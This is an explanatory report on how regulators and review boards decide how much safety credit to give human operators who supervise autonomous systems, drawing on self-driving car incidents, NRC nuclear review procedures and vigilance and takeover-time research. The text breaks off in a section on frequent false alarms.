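# How regulators and review boards weigh human operators' judgements of danger in autonomous systems

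## What it means to weigh an operator's judgement

An autonomous system is a machine that can make decisions without direct human control. Many such systems go into use on the understanding that a person will watch them and step in if something goes wrong. Examples include a test driver in a self-driving car, a pilot supervising an autopilot, and a shift crew in the control room of a chemical plant. Regulators, certification bodies, accident investigators and research ethics committees have to decide how far to rely on these people before the machine enters service, and often again after an accident. This report calls all of these bodies "reviewers".

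Suppose a test driver is in a self-driving car on a city street, and a cyclist ahead drifts towards the lane. The car keeps its speed and seems not to have detected the cyclist, so the driver brakes, and nobody is hurt.

A reviewer can ask three questions about this event: whether people in that seat can be a good enough safeguard to justify testing the car in traffic, what the driver's braking shows about the car, and whether the decision to brake was reasonable given what the driver could see at the time. These questions are easily confused, and their answers often differ. One successful intervention is weak evidence of how often drivers intervene when they need to, and a driver may reasonably brake for a cyclist that the car had tracked all along.

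Waymo's *Beyond the bike lane* (2021) describes a person in Phoenix who was cycling on the sidewalk and fell into the road in front of one of the company's self-driving cars. The test drivers took over and brought the car to a safe stop. Waymo then simulated the scene without the takeover and found that the car would have responded safely by itself. The car had also moved over beforehand to give the cyclist more room. If that result is right, the takeover was unnecessary, but it was still clearly reasonable, since the drivers had only a moment to act and couldn't run a simulation first. The incident is mild evidence that such drivers are a good safeguard, because they noticed a sudden event and reacted in time. A reviewer would still want to see the replay, because Waymo ran it on its own simulator and reported the result in a company blog post.

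### Operators, credit and safety cases

An operator is a person who supervises an autonomous system and can stop or correct it, on the spot or from a distance. An intervention is any act by which an operator stops, overrides or takes over from the machine. The job can be demanding. The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the state's 2026 rules for self-driving cars, says a test driver must monitor the surrounding traffic, the response of the steering and brakes, and how the automated driving system handles the situation. The driver must also be able to take over immediately.

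Credit is the risk reduction that a reviewer lets an applicant claim for the operator's action. Suppose a car left to itself would cause one serious collision in 10,000 hours of driving, and the company argues that its test drivers would prevent nine out of ten. If the reviewer accepts this, the company may present a risk of one collision in 100,000 hours. In *The Role of the Human in an Autonomous System*, Alexander, Herbert and Kelly treat an operator on standby as a safety function, and point out that somebody then has to argue that the function will work reliably. They add that discussions of autonomous systems often ignore or downplay this step. They recommend starting the analysis with the machine alone, leaving out any operator who is there only for safety. A reviewer can then see the hazards without the operator's protection, and how much of the claimed reduction comes from the human.

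An applicant makes such claims in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)* (Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) divides the main claim into two parts: that the system is safe within its defined operating conditions, and that it remains safe outside them, for instance when a human takes over as planned. If an operator takes over at the edge of those conditions, the applicant must therefore include the operator in the argument and support that part with evidence too. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) notes that handing control back to a human is sometimes impracticable or unethical. In those situations, the machine has to keep itself safe.

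Some reviewers see more of the evidence than others. The California DMV asks companies to describe how their evidence supports the safety case, but does not ask for all of the evidence, which may be highly technical and very long. The regulator may therefore receive a claim about operators without the data behind it.

### Four outcomes

On any given occasion there is danger or there is none, and the operator stops the machine or does not. That gives four combinations.

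| | Operator stops the machine | Operator does not stop it |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger** | Timely stop | Missed danger |
| **No danger** | Needless stop | Normal running |

A missed danger is a dangerous situation in which the operator did not intervene, or did so too late. A driver who brakes half a second too late has missed the danger, even though the log contains an intervention. A needless stop is an intervention in a situation that would have ended safely without it. Calling a stop needless does not blame the operator. The Phoenix stop was sensible even if it was needless, as Waymo's replay indicates.

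Since no operator can recognise danger perfectly, fewer errors of one kind tend to mean more of the other. A driver who waits to be sure will make fewer needless stops but will sometimes wait too long. An employer can instruct drivers to be more or less cautious, but such instructions do not make them better at telling danger from safety.

Real events fit the table less neatly. Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026), in *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, drove a Volkswagen van with open-source self-driving software over 236 km of city streets, rural roads and highway, in 26 rides. They recorded 30 interventions, and an expert went through the logs afterwards and sorted them into five classes:

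- critical failures, where an accident was highly probable without the intervention;
- precautionary interventions, where the van was misbehaving for a while but would probably have recovered;
- interventions that only prevented a traffic violation, such as running a red light;
- deadlocks, where the van had stopped safely and could not get going again;
- false positives, where the van was operating safely and legally throughout.

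Precautionary interventions are hard to judge. Strictly speaking, these stops were needless, because the ride would probably have ended safely anyway. But the software had gone wrong, and an engineer would want to know about it, so an intervention that wasn't needed for safety can still be valuable evidence about the machine. Deadlocks are hard to judge for a different reason, because the operator intervenes to get the vehicle moving and there may be no danger at all.

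Six of the 30 interventions were false positives, and five of those six came while the van was approaching objects it had already detected. Seegert and colleagues read this as a lack of trust on the driver's part. That may be right, but the same tests suggest that braking early may have been reasonable. In eight other cases the software lost track of an object that was still there. Once the object was a bus directly ahead, and the van began to accelerate towards it. A driver who has seen this happen has good reason to brake early for the next obstacle, because they cannot tell from the seat whether the software is still tracking it. The team worked only from recorded data, without the drivers' own accounts, so the study cannot show why they braked.

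### Who the reviewers are and what they can decide

Licensing regulators have the strongest powers because they can keep a machine out of use. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes permits issued in stages. The maker of a light self-driving vehicle must complete 50,000 miles with a safety driver before driverless testing, and another 50,000 without one before commercial use. Under earlier rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Now it can also reduce a company's fleet, area or hours, or order a test driver back into the car.

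An order of that last kind gives credit to a person directly. The regulator has lost confidence in the machine and relies on a human to compensate. California did this with Pony.ai, whose test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign in October 2021. The department took away the company's permit, and when it gave the permit back in late 2022, it required a safety driver. But the car had crashed within 2.5 seconds of its driving software shutting down, so a driver may well not have prevented the crash.

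Certification bodies check a product against a published standard and issue or withhold a certificate. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026) cites one such standard, UL 4600 from Underwriters Laboratories, and an assessment of automated vehicles by the German certification company TÜV SÜD. Certification still requires judgement, because standards for autonomous systems leave much unspecified. McDermid and colleagues observe that these standards mostly set goals, and that the more general frameworks lack objective criteria for compliance. Certifiers often have no numerical threshold for deciding whether an operator is reliable enough.

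Accident investigators can usually only make recommendations. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) cannot impose its conclusions. It addresses recommendations to regulators, manufacturers and operating companies, and follows each one until it closes the file, usually several years later. NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* reports that in 2025 the board issued 131 recommendations, and closed 67 responses as acceptable and nine as unacceptable.

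Ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards, can approve a study on people, demand changes, refuse it, or halt it after it has begun. When the study involves an autonomous device, the committee may rely on a clinician to notice trouble and switch the device off. It then faces the same problem as the licensing authority for a car.

### Too much credit and too little

Giving too much credit to an operator's judgement can leave a system without a technical safeguard it needs. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road at night in Tempe, Arizona. *Criminal Liability in AI-Enabled Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) recounts that Uber had disabled the self-driving system's emergency braking to reduce conflicts with the human driver's interventions. This had some justification, since two controllers acting at once can interfere with each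 other, but it left the driver as the only protection against a software failure, and she was not paying attention. The NTSB criticised both her inattention and Uber's safety culture.

Alexander and colleagues had warned against this habit of answering every hazard with "It's ok, the operator will prevent that." They describe a related mistake with crewless vehicles, where having nobody on board lowers the risk to life and engineers then use that same reduction to justify several other risks. Operator credit invites the same error. A company that removes an automatic brake because a driver is present has already counted the driver as the brake's replacement, and cannot also list the driver as an extra layer of protection. Aviation has an example in the Boeing 737 MAX, whose approval rested partly on assumptions about how pilots would react. Alexander and colleagues concede that naming a single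 responsible operator is legally and politically convenient, but they think it tends to concentrate blame in one place and produce a poor approach to safety.

Human judgement can also undo a correct decision by the machine. On January 12, 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a prompt to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. A remote assistant advises a driverless vehicle from a distance without steering or braking it. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and the board has not yet determined the cause. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so the assistant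 was not the only one to get it wrong. But the car had already stopped, and a system that gave the assistant's answer less weight might have kept it there.

Giving operators' judgements too little credit causes a different harm. A company that attributes interventions to nervous drivers ignores warnings, and in the German tests that would have meant ignoring a van's failure to keep track of a bus. It may also teach people not to stop the machine. The Drive's *Being a Tesla Self-Driving Tester Sounds Like the Most Stressful Job Ever*, which recounts a Business Insider investigation, reports that supervisors told Tesla test drivers they had taken over too soon, and that drivers felt they had to let risky situations continue in order to keep their jobs. One former driver, John Bernal, said his training was to "wait until the wheels touched the white line" before braking hard. These are second-hand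 accounts from drivers. If they are accurate, the practice would have reduced needless stops but increased missed dangers, and the car's record would have improved without any change to the car. Companies had a further motive to discourage stops in California, which published counts of disengagements (occasions when the driver or the system switches off the automated driving) until it dropped the reports in April 2026.

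Waymo described the opposite policy in a 2016 filing. It directed its test drivers to take control as often as they felt necessary, and its system recorded the circumstances each time for later review. This seems better for a test programme because it keeps the drivers' warnings and lets engineers sort them afterwards. However, a car that brakes for no visible reason may surprise the driver behind. The California State Assembly notes that rear-end collisions made up 58% of the self-driving car crashes on file with California for 2018 to 2022, though that figure covers rear-end crashes of every cause.

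A reviewer first checks whether the operator has time to act at all, then considers studies of people who supervise machines, estimates of how reliable those people are, and trials with real operators. After that, the reviewer considers who has the last word when operator and machine disagree, what can be learned about the machine from a record of interventions, and how to judge a single decision after the event.

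## Checking whether the operator has time to act

Even an operator who recognises every danger gives no protection if the harm occurs before they can act. Reviewers therefore compare the time available with the time required. The time available runs from the first sign of danger to the last moment at which action can still prevent harm. The time required is how long an operator needs to notice the sign, understand it, decide what to do and do it. If the time required is longer, reviewers should not count the operator as a safeguard.

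The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses the country's reactors, has an unusually explicit procedure for this comparison. Most reactor safety systems start automatically, but a company that runs a plant sometimes asks to rely on people instead, for example to start a pump or close a valve. The procedure for judging these requests is in an attachment to *Standard Review Plan 18.0 Human Factors Engineering* (2016). It is guidance for NRC staff, so a company may use another method if it explains how that method meets the regulations.

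### Two mistaken estimates

Companies had already misjudged both durations. In *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997), the NRC warned that more plants were replacing automatic actions with manual ones or changing the response times they expected of operators, often without properly considering human performance.

At the Prairie Island plant, the problem was whether operators would have enough time to act. After tests in 1995, engineers concluded that an emergency intake line could not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake if the river was low. The company planned to have operators shut off nonessential uses of the water. It assumed they would have time because a canal not designed to withstand earthquakes would keep supplying water for at least an hour, and the river would not drop to its low level during that hour. The NRC objected to the reliance on the canal and to the new opportunities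 for operator error, and took enforcement action that included a civil penalty.

At Salem Unit 2, the company had too little evidence of how long operators would need. After a leak of reactor coolant, emergency pumps draw water from a storage tank, and operators must switch the system to recirculation as the tank runs down. The switchover already involved more than ten manual actions. In 1996 the company rewrote the procedure and assumed that crews would have 11.3 minutes to complete it after a small leak. It could not show that they would finish in time in the worst case, in which a certain valve failed to close automatically. The plant's simulator could not reproduce that failure, so the crew trials left out the extra steps it would require. The company's analysis also ignored plausible operator errors.

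The notice repeats an older NRC position that "operator action cannot be a substitute for automatic safety limit protection." The agency allowed some exceptions but expected them to be temporary. Uber made a similar substitution when it relied on its test driver instead of automatic emergency braking.

### The four phases

The company first estimates the time available and the time required. It works out the time available from the plant's physical response to the accident. To estimate the time required, it lists what the operators must do, down to acknowledging an alarm or checking that a valve is open, and estimates how long each step takes, including diagnosis, communication and walking to the equipment. The company may include only alarms, displays and controls that would still work during the accident. It must also assume the smallest crew that the plant's operating rules permit, or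 add the time needed to call in more people.

The estimates can come from interviews, operating experience, computer models, mock-ups or panels of experts, although the NRC warns that expert judgement is open to bias. Another source is ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American standard that sets time intervals for safety-related operator actions. The intervals are deliberately cautious, so operators should normally be able to act faster. The standard also bars a company from leaving an action to an operator if a single wrong manipulation could take the plant outside its design requirements. The NRC still accepts the standard's way of dividing a task into steps, but cautions that the intervals were validated on analog controls and may not be accurate with other controls.

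The company then adds a margin for uncertainty. One acceptable margin is the longest time a crew would need to recover from any single plausible error. If it would take three minutes to recover from starting the wrong pump and four to recover from opening the wrong valve, the margin is four minutes. The NRC has set no time above which an action is exempt from evaluation, but its staff look more closely when the time available exceeds the time required by less than 30 minutes.

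In the second phase, preliminary validation, people who did not carry out the analysis check it. This separation helps expose assumptions the analysts never wrote down. The validation team includes operators, engineers who know the system and human factors specialists. They may talk through the steps at a table, walk through them at a mock-up, or try part of the task on a simulator. When the gap is under 30 minutes, the team must use at least two methods, because a small error in either duration could reverse the conclusion. If the team cannot show that manual action will work, the company has to change its approach and should consider automation.

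Crews then go through full trials, responding to the simulated accident in real time on a simulator that reproduces the plant. At an existing plant, every crew takes part, and members who need a licence must hold a current one for that reactor unit. A new design has no licensed operators yet, so people licensed on the same general type of reactor can stand in. The actions must appear in the plant's written procedures. If an action takes place outside the control room, crews perform it on the real equipment or an accurate copy, and the trial accounts for travel, lighting and harsh conditions.

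The crews' mean time must be no longer than the estimated time required, and each crew's time plus the margin must be shorter than the time available. If the crews miss either limit, the company must revise its approach and repeat the analysis and validation, and it can again consider automation.

The last phase is long-term monitoring, which is needed because operators' skills fade and plants change. The company has to track whether operators can still perform the action, and protect the relevant procedure steps from accidental changes. It does not have to repeat the full trials, and it keeps the results on site for inspectors instead of sending them to the NRC, so the regulator may find it harder to see a gradual decline in performance than a failure in the original trials.

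### A worked example

Suppose a crew has 20 minutes to restore cooling after an alarm. The company estimates that the work takes 10 minutes and adds a 4-minute margin. On paper, the total of 14 minutes fits within the 20 available. But the time available exceeds the estimate by less than 30 minutes, so the company needs at least two validation methods before the full trials. The table shows four possible results for five crews. All the numbers are invented.

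| Crew times (minutes) | Mean (must be 10 or less) | Slowest crew plus margin (must be under 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 9, 9, 11, 12 | 9.8: pass | 16: pass |
| 8, 9, 9, 11, 17 | 10.8: fail | 21: fail |
| 7, 7, 7, 8, 17 | 9.2: pass | 21: fail |
| 11, 11, 11, 11, 11 | 11: fail | 15: pass |

In the second row, every crew finished within the 20 minutes. The company still fails, because the slowest crew had only three minutes to spare and a single error could add four. The third row shows why a good average is not enough. Four fast crews bring the average time down, but the slow crew may be on shift when the accident happens.

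The crews in the last row all had ample time, but each took longer than the company had predicted. The delay is a reason to doubt the rest of the company's analysis, even though the action looks safe. Passing both tests does not show how often crews would fail in a real accident, which has to be estimated separately.

### Actions that are possible and actions that are dependable

The crew that took 17 minutes showed that the action was possible in the time available. In its 2007 report *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852), the NRC calls such an action feasible and distinguishes it from a reliable one. One success in three attempts is enough to show feasibility. A reliable action must also be dependably repeatable by different crews, under somewhat varying conditions, with a high success rate, though the definition gives no figure for "high".

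The distinction grew out of fire protection. In 1975 a fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged cables for both the main and backup safety equipment. The NRC then required plants to separate the two with fire barriers, or with distance plus fire detectors and automatic suppression. Some plants later relied instead on operators to go out into the plant during a fire and work the equipment by hand. Many of these plants had no NRC approval for this. Because the operators were replacing walls and sprinklers, the agency wanted evidence that they would be dependable too.

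A successful drill is weak evidence that an operator would have time to act in a real fire, because drills tend to be easier. In a fire, the operator may meet smoke, a locked door or a stiff valve wheel, or may be at the far end of the plant when the alarm sounds. People also differ in strength and in how well they work in breathing apparatus. The NRC therefore asks for more time than the drill took. A panel of experts convened in 2004 suggested that doubling the drill time would reasonably cover these uncertainties. The agency published the panel's work as an illustration and did not make the factor of two a requirement.

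The choice of crew can matter as much as the choice of margin. NUREG-1852 accepts an initial demonstration by one randomly selected crew. If the NRC applied the factor of two to the first row of the table, a crew that took 9 minutes would need 18 minutes available and pass, while the crew that took 12 would need 24 and fail. Testing every crew, as the later review plan calls for at existing plants, keeps the result from depending on which crew is selected.

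The time available also affects how much analysis is worthwhile. The NRC expects a short justification to be enough when the operator has several hours to do a simple task. It concedes that a pass-or-fail analysis of this kind may not be possible when the operator has tens of minutes at most and the task is complicated.

### Matching the review to the risk

Full trials take a lot of work, and many manual actions matter little to safety. The NRC's *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764), also from 2007, helps the agency's staff decide how deeply to examine each action.

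The screening uses the plant's risk model, which estimates how often the reactor core would be damaged. Analysts set the operator's chance of failure to 100% and recalculate. The new frequency divided by the original is called the risk achievement worth. For example, if the model predicts one core-damage accident in 100,000 years of operation, and five if operators never perform the action, the risk achievement worth is 5. With this measure, analysts can see how much depends on the operator without estimating how reliable the operator is. Alexander and colleagues similarly advise analysing the machine alone first.

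A second measure, Fussell-Vesely importance, gives the action's relative contribution to the plant's existing risk. The two measures can give different results because an action that operators almost never get wrong may contribute little to existing risk, even though failing to perform it could be disastrous.

Reviewers can then use their own judgement to adjust the result. They ask, for instance, whether the change gives people a task that a machine used to do, leaves them less time, or requires one operator to do the work of two. The outcome is one of three levels of review.

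| Level | Risk | What reviewers examine | Trials with operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | High | Task analysis, staffing, displays, procedures, training and later monitoring, in detail | More than one crew |
| II | Medium | Similar topics in less detail | A realistic walkthrough with at least one crew |
| III | Low | Mainly whether the low rating is correct | Usually none |

In making the final decision, staff consider whether operators can perform the action and whether the plant keeps several independent protections, as well as the numbers. High-risk manual actions are generally undesirable, but some plants have them, including the kind of cooling switchover that caused trouble at Salem.

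The screening can only be as accurate as the risk model. The NRC usually treats an action missing from the model as unimportant, but it warns that a new action may be missing because nobody has analysed it. That warning matters for new kinds of autonomous system, where a company may not yet know which interventions the system's safety depends on.

### Reactors that claim no credit for operators

In 2026 the NRC made it easier to license a plant that needs no credited human action. It finalised new licensing rules, called Part 53, in March, according to *NRC unveils Part 53 final rule* (Nuclear News, 2026). The rules took effect on April 29 and are optional, according to Hogan Lovells' *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, so developers can still apply under the older rules, for which the NRC wrote its review plan.

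Part 53 of the US federal regulations creates a category called the "self-reliant-mitigation facility". *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, in the regulations' online edition (eCFR), lists the criteria. Such a plant must meet its safety limits without relying on human action to control an accident. The company's risk assessment and its analysis of which tasks belong to people and which to machines must both confirm this. The plant's backup layers of protection must not need important human actions either. No plausible human error may disable the safety features, and no equipment failure may plausibly require someone to operate them by hand.

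The rule on errors protects the plant from operators' mistakes by requiring a company to consider what happens if operators intervene wrongly, even if it claims no credit for their actions.

These plants will still have operators. Perkins Coie's *NRC Finalizes New Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework* says that they will be "generally licensed" rather than individually licensed, as operators at other plants must be. Under eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations*, every Part 53 plant must allow its operators to start a reactor shutdown immediately from wherever they work. However, the company is not allowed to rely on them doing so when it shows that the plant is safe. The same arrangement could suit other autonomous systems if an unnecessary stop is safe, which is harder to ensure for a car on a motorway.

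Plants that depend on operators must support their proposed staffing with human factors analyses. K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) notes that Part 53 lets companies tailor operator numbers in this way, whereas the older rules would require an exemption. Evidence about what a crew can do in the time available may become more important for these plants.

### When the time available is seconds

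The NRC's method suits other control rooms where danger develops over many minutes, such as those of chemical plants. On the road, nearly every hazard leaves far less time than the 30-minute threshold, as in the Pony.ai crash. Reviewers can still compare the time available with the time required, but the result depends heavily on when they start counting.

In another invented example, a self-driving car is travelling at 50 km/h when a pedestrian comes into view 40 metres ahead. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs about 14 metres to stop. The test driver can therefore wait 26 metres, or 1.9 seconds, after the pedestrian appears before braking. But the car normally brakes for pedestrians by itself, at a gentler 3.5 metres per second squared, which takes about 28 metres. A driver who expects this will see the first sign of a fault when the car is 28 metres from the pedestrian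 and has not started to slow, which leaves only one second to start braking hard.

The company could tell its drivers to brake as soon as they see a pedestrian. This would give them almost another second, but they would stop needlessly whenever the car was about to brake anyway. A reviewer should check the time claimed in the safety case against the instructions drivers receive. A company cannot fairly claim 1.9 seconds if it discourages early takeovers, as Tesla's supervisors reportedly did.

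It is also hard to provide a margin for recovering from an error, because a driver who reaches for the wrong pedal may use up the whole second. A reviewer who applied the NRC's tests strictly would give drivers no credit for this hazard and would favour automatic braking. That seems right for this hazard, but test drivers can still help with hazards that develop more slowly, such as a car that stops for no reason in a live lane with traffic still far behind. A reviewer can sort hazards by the time they allow and give credit only where drivers have enough.

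Several parts of the method depend on conditions that a road vehicle lacks:

- Nuclear operators follow written procedures. Nobody can consult one in two seconds, so a driver has to rely on training and habit.
- Control rooms have crews whose members can check one another. A test driver may be alone.
- A plant's simulator reproduces one known installation and a defined set of accidents. Traffic is much more varied, and Salem's simulator lacked the failure that mattered even in a plant.

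Other parts carry over well. A reviewer can insist that someone other than the original analyst check the estimates, that the estimates cover the slowest drivers as well as the average, and that the company keep testing drivers after approval. The rule about counting only working alarms is especially useful. If a car's software fails to detect a pedestrian, a screen that displays detected objects will not warn the driver, so the company should not count it as a warning. For a remote operator, the time required must also include delays in the video and control links, much as a plant's estimate must include the time it takes to walk to a valve.

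When people are too slow to respond, designers can sometimes give them more time. A vehicle that can stop safely by itself and then request help gives a person much longer to think. But extra time does not guarantee a correct judgement. The remote assistant in the Austin school bus case faced no imminent collision and still answered wrongly.

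## What studies show about people who supervise machines

Having enough time to act helps only if the operator is watching and recognises the danger. Psychologists have studied how well people do this since the 1940s, first with laboratory displays and later with simulated aircraft and automated cars. Their experiments give reviewers good reason to doubt that an operator will stay alert for a whole shift. The experiments are less informative about whether operators judge danger correctly, because many measured only how fast people responded.

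### Watching for long periods

In 1948 the psychologist Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory study of vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews his work and the research that followed. Mackworth's volunteers missed more targets after the first half hour, and urging them to be especially attentive made no difference. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on their performance reduced or removed the decline. In a later experiment, 30-second breaks every five minutes markedly reduced it. A company that schedules breaks therefore has a better argument than one that only tells its drivers to stay alert.

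Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for road hazards during a 40-minute simulated drive in an automated car. As the drive went on, participants detected a much smaller share of the hazards and responded more slowly. They also rated the task as demanding and stressful, so they probably didn't get worse because they had little to do and relaxed.

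*Underload on the Road* (2021) describes an experiment on a real highway, where drivers pressed a button whenever they felt a vibration. They responded more slowly with partial automation than when driving themselves, and more slowly still in the second half of the automated drive. The test shows that drivers had less attention to spare, but it doesn't show how they would respond to a hazard.

Other results are weaker. In *Mind the road* (2025), a simulator study, neither time nor automation had a significant overall effect on how fast people responded in a hazard detection task, though response times rose gradually under automation and stayed fairly stable in manual driving. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment*, which deals with professional air traffic controllers, cites a 15% fall in detection over 30 minutes of monotonous work. Because the results vary this much,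 a reviewer cannot apply one figure for the decline to every job. It makes more sense to ask the company how its own operators perform at the end of a shift.

### Why people miss more as time passes

An operator may start missing dangers for several reasons, each with a different remedy. Signal detection theory, which psychologists began applying to vigilance in the early 1960s, separates two of them. The operator's sensitivity, or ability to tell danger from safety, may fall. The operator may also adopt a stricter criterion, which means requiring more evidence before responding. A stricter criterion leads to fewer needless stops but more missed dangers.

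Researchers often express sensitivity as a number called d′ ("d-prime"). They take the share of dangers that a person responds to and the share of safe scenes that the person wrongly responds to, convert each into a position on a standard bell curve, and subtract the second from the first. A driver who stops in 84% of dangerous scenes and 16% of safe ones has positions of +1 and −1, so d′ is 2. A driver who only guesses stops equally often in both and has a d′ of 0.

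The invented figures below show one driver at the start of a shift and three ways in which the same driver might get worse.

| | Stops per 100 dangerous scenes | Stops per 100 safe scenes | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the shift | 84 | 16 | 2.0 |
| Later: wants more evidence before stopping | 69 | 7 | 2.0 |
| Later: less able to tell danger from safety | 69 | 16 | 1.5 |
| Later: not watching 18% of the time | 69 | 13 | 1.6 |

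In each case the driver now misses 31 dangers in 100 instead of 16, so an experimenter who counted only detections could not distinguish the three cases. Telling drivers to stop earlier would help only those who had become reluctant to stop. A driver who had become worse at recognising danger might need a rest or a clearer view of what the machine is doing.

Psychologists still disagree about which explanation matters most. In 1979 Raja Parasuraman had people listen for target sounds during three 15-minute blocks. Detections and false reports both fell in all four versions of the task, which suggests that listeners became less willing to report a target. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell targets from other sounds, fell in only one version, where the sounds came quickly and listeners had to compare each one with a remembered standard. In a 1995 meta-analysis of 138 experimental conditions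 in 42 studies, See and colleagues found a loss of sensitivity in most of them.

According to Klein and Feltmate, researchers have recently challenged that finding. Many of the studies recorded very few false reports, which makes sensitivity hard to estimate. Another problem is that people who stop watching for a while make fewer reports, both correct and false. In the data, this can look like a stricter criterion and lower sensitivity, as in the last row of the table.

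In older research, the psychologist Donald Broadbent found that detections did not decline over time when the signal stayed on instead of vanishing after a moment. Over a shift, operators should therefore detect a warning light more reliably if it stays lit until someone responds than if it flashes briefly. The finding is less useful on the road, where a hazard may stay in view but the operator has to notice it in time to avoid a collision.

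### Supervising a machine that usually works

Automation complacency is reduced watchfulness in people who supervise a machine that usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching failures. Forty people used a flight simulation on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that the system missed.

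In one experiment, the system caught a constant share of the malfunctions for some participants, either low or high. For others, its reliability switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting the malfunctions it missed. Drivers in a test programme may similarly perform well while the software is erratic and then become less watchful once it becomes consistent, so a company that measured its drivers' performance early on should measure it again.

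In the 1993 experiment, participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, whether or not the system's reliability varied. That seems to conflict with the results of Greenlee and colleagues, whose drivers had little else to do and still got worse. The displays may explain the difference, since a malfunction on a computer screen is probably easier to spot than a hazard in traffic, but the experiments do not establish this. The 1993 result is still a reason to check what else the operator has to do, because a test driver who also types notes about the software is more like the participants who missed failures.

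### How long drivers take to regain control

Some automated cars let the driver look away from the road but issue a takeover request when the system reaches its limits. Researchers usually define takeover time as the interval between that request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on the subject and cites an earlier meta-analysis of 520 takeover cases, in which study means ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds and the overall average was 2.72 seconds.

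They also cite 1,143 takeovers from four vehicle manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds. In the earlier pedestrian example, a test driver who waits for the car to brake by itself would be too late at either average. A driver who brakes on seeing the pedestrian would be in time at the manufacturers' average but not at the meta-analysis average.

Takeover times are also skewed, so some drivers need much longer than the average, and a carmaker that designs for the average will leave them too little time.

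Drivers' time to take control depends partly on how much notice the car gives them. With little notice, they tend to respond quickly but badly, often overreacting. More notice makes them slower and steadier, although the benefit levels off. Researchers often allow seven seconds, and some have found that drivers still have a poor grasp of the situation at that point. Among recent simulator studies, *Highly automated driving* (2025) allowed eight seconds, and *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving* (2025), where drivers might have been asleep, allowed 30. A company cannot apply the mean response time from one such experiment to a car that gives a different amount of notice.

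Liang and colleagues suggest that a car should predict how long its driver will need to take over and then add a buffer. They compared the warning times that earlier studies recommended with the takeover times in those studies, and found an average buffer of 6.00 seconds on top of an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 240 metres in the combined 8.65 seconds.

Real cars may give far less warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* (2025) reports tests of two vehicles in situations that their lane-keeping could not handle. On average, one issued a takeover request 0.56 seconds before leaving its lane, and the other 0.47 seconds before. Hardly anyone can respond that quickly, so drivers of these vehicles would have to notice the problem without help. A reviewer should therefore give more weight to the vigilance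 experiments than to studies in which every request comes early enough for the driver to respond.

### What reaction times leave out

A driver can react quickly but still struggle to regain control of the car. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022), drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react by pressing a takeover button, then another 3.89 seconds to regain control. Reaction times ranged from 1.95 to 5.55 seconds, while the time to regain control ranged from 0.05 to 21.20 seconds, so measuring only reaction time would have missed most of the variation.

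A more basic problem is that reaction time does not show whether the driver was right to react. In *Impact of SA-related visual characteristics on driver takeover reaction time* (2026), drivers received a warning five seconds before a critical event, and the researchers timed how long they took to press a button. Drivers in such an experiment do not have to judge whether there is danger, because the warning already signals it, so their best strategy is to press the button every time, as fast as possible.

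Suppose two test drivers each meet 20 dangerous scenes and 200 safe ones, and both respond quickly enough to prevent a crash when they brake. The first brakes after 0.8 seconds whenever anything moves near the car, and so stops in all 220 scenes. The second takes 1.2 seconds and stops in 19 of the dangerous scenes and four of the safe ones. The first driver misses nothing but shows no ability to tell danger from safety. The second has much better judgement, despite missing one danger. A comparison of reaction times would show only that the first driver was faster. It would also leave out the second driver's miss, because there is no reaction time to record when a driver doesn't brake.

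A useful experiment therefore includes safe scenes as well as dangerous ones and counts both missed dangers and false alarms. The laboratory studies that used signal detection theory did this, but with tones and flashes. *Mind the road* cites later work by Greenlee and colleagues that examined false alarms and sensitivity during simulated drives. Performance deteriorated over time under partial automation but not in manual driving. These measures are better evidence about judgement than reaction times, although pressing a button for a hazard is still easier than deciding whether a car that has probably detected the hazard will respond to it.

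### Frequent false alarms

If danger is rare, most alarms will be false, even from a very accurate warning system. Suppose a system detects 99% of dangers and sounds in only 1% of safe scenes, and that one scene in 1,000 is dangerous. In 100,000 scenes, the operator will hear 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. An operator who learns from experience that about ten in eleven alarms are false may start to respond slowly, or not at all.

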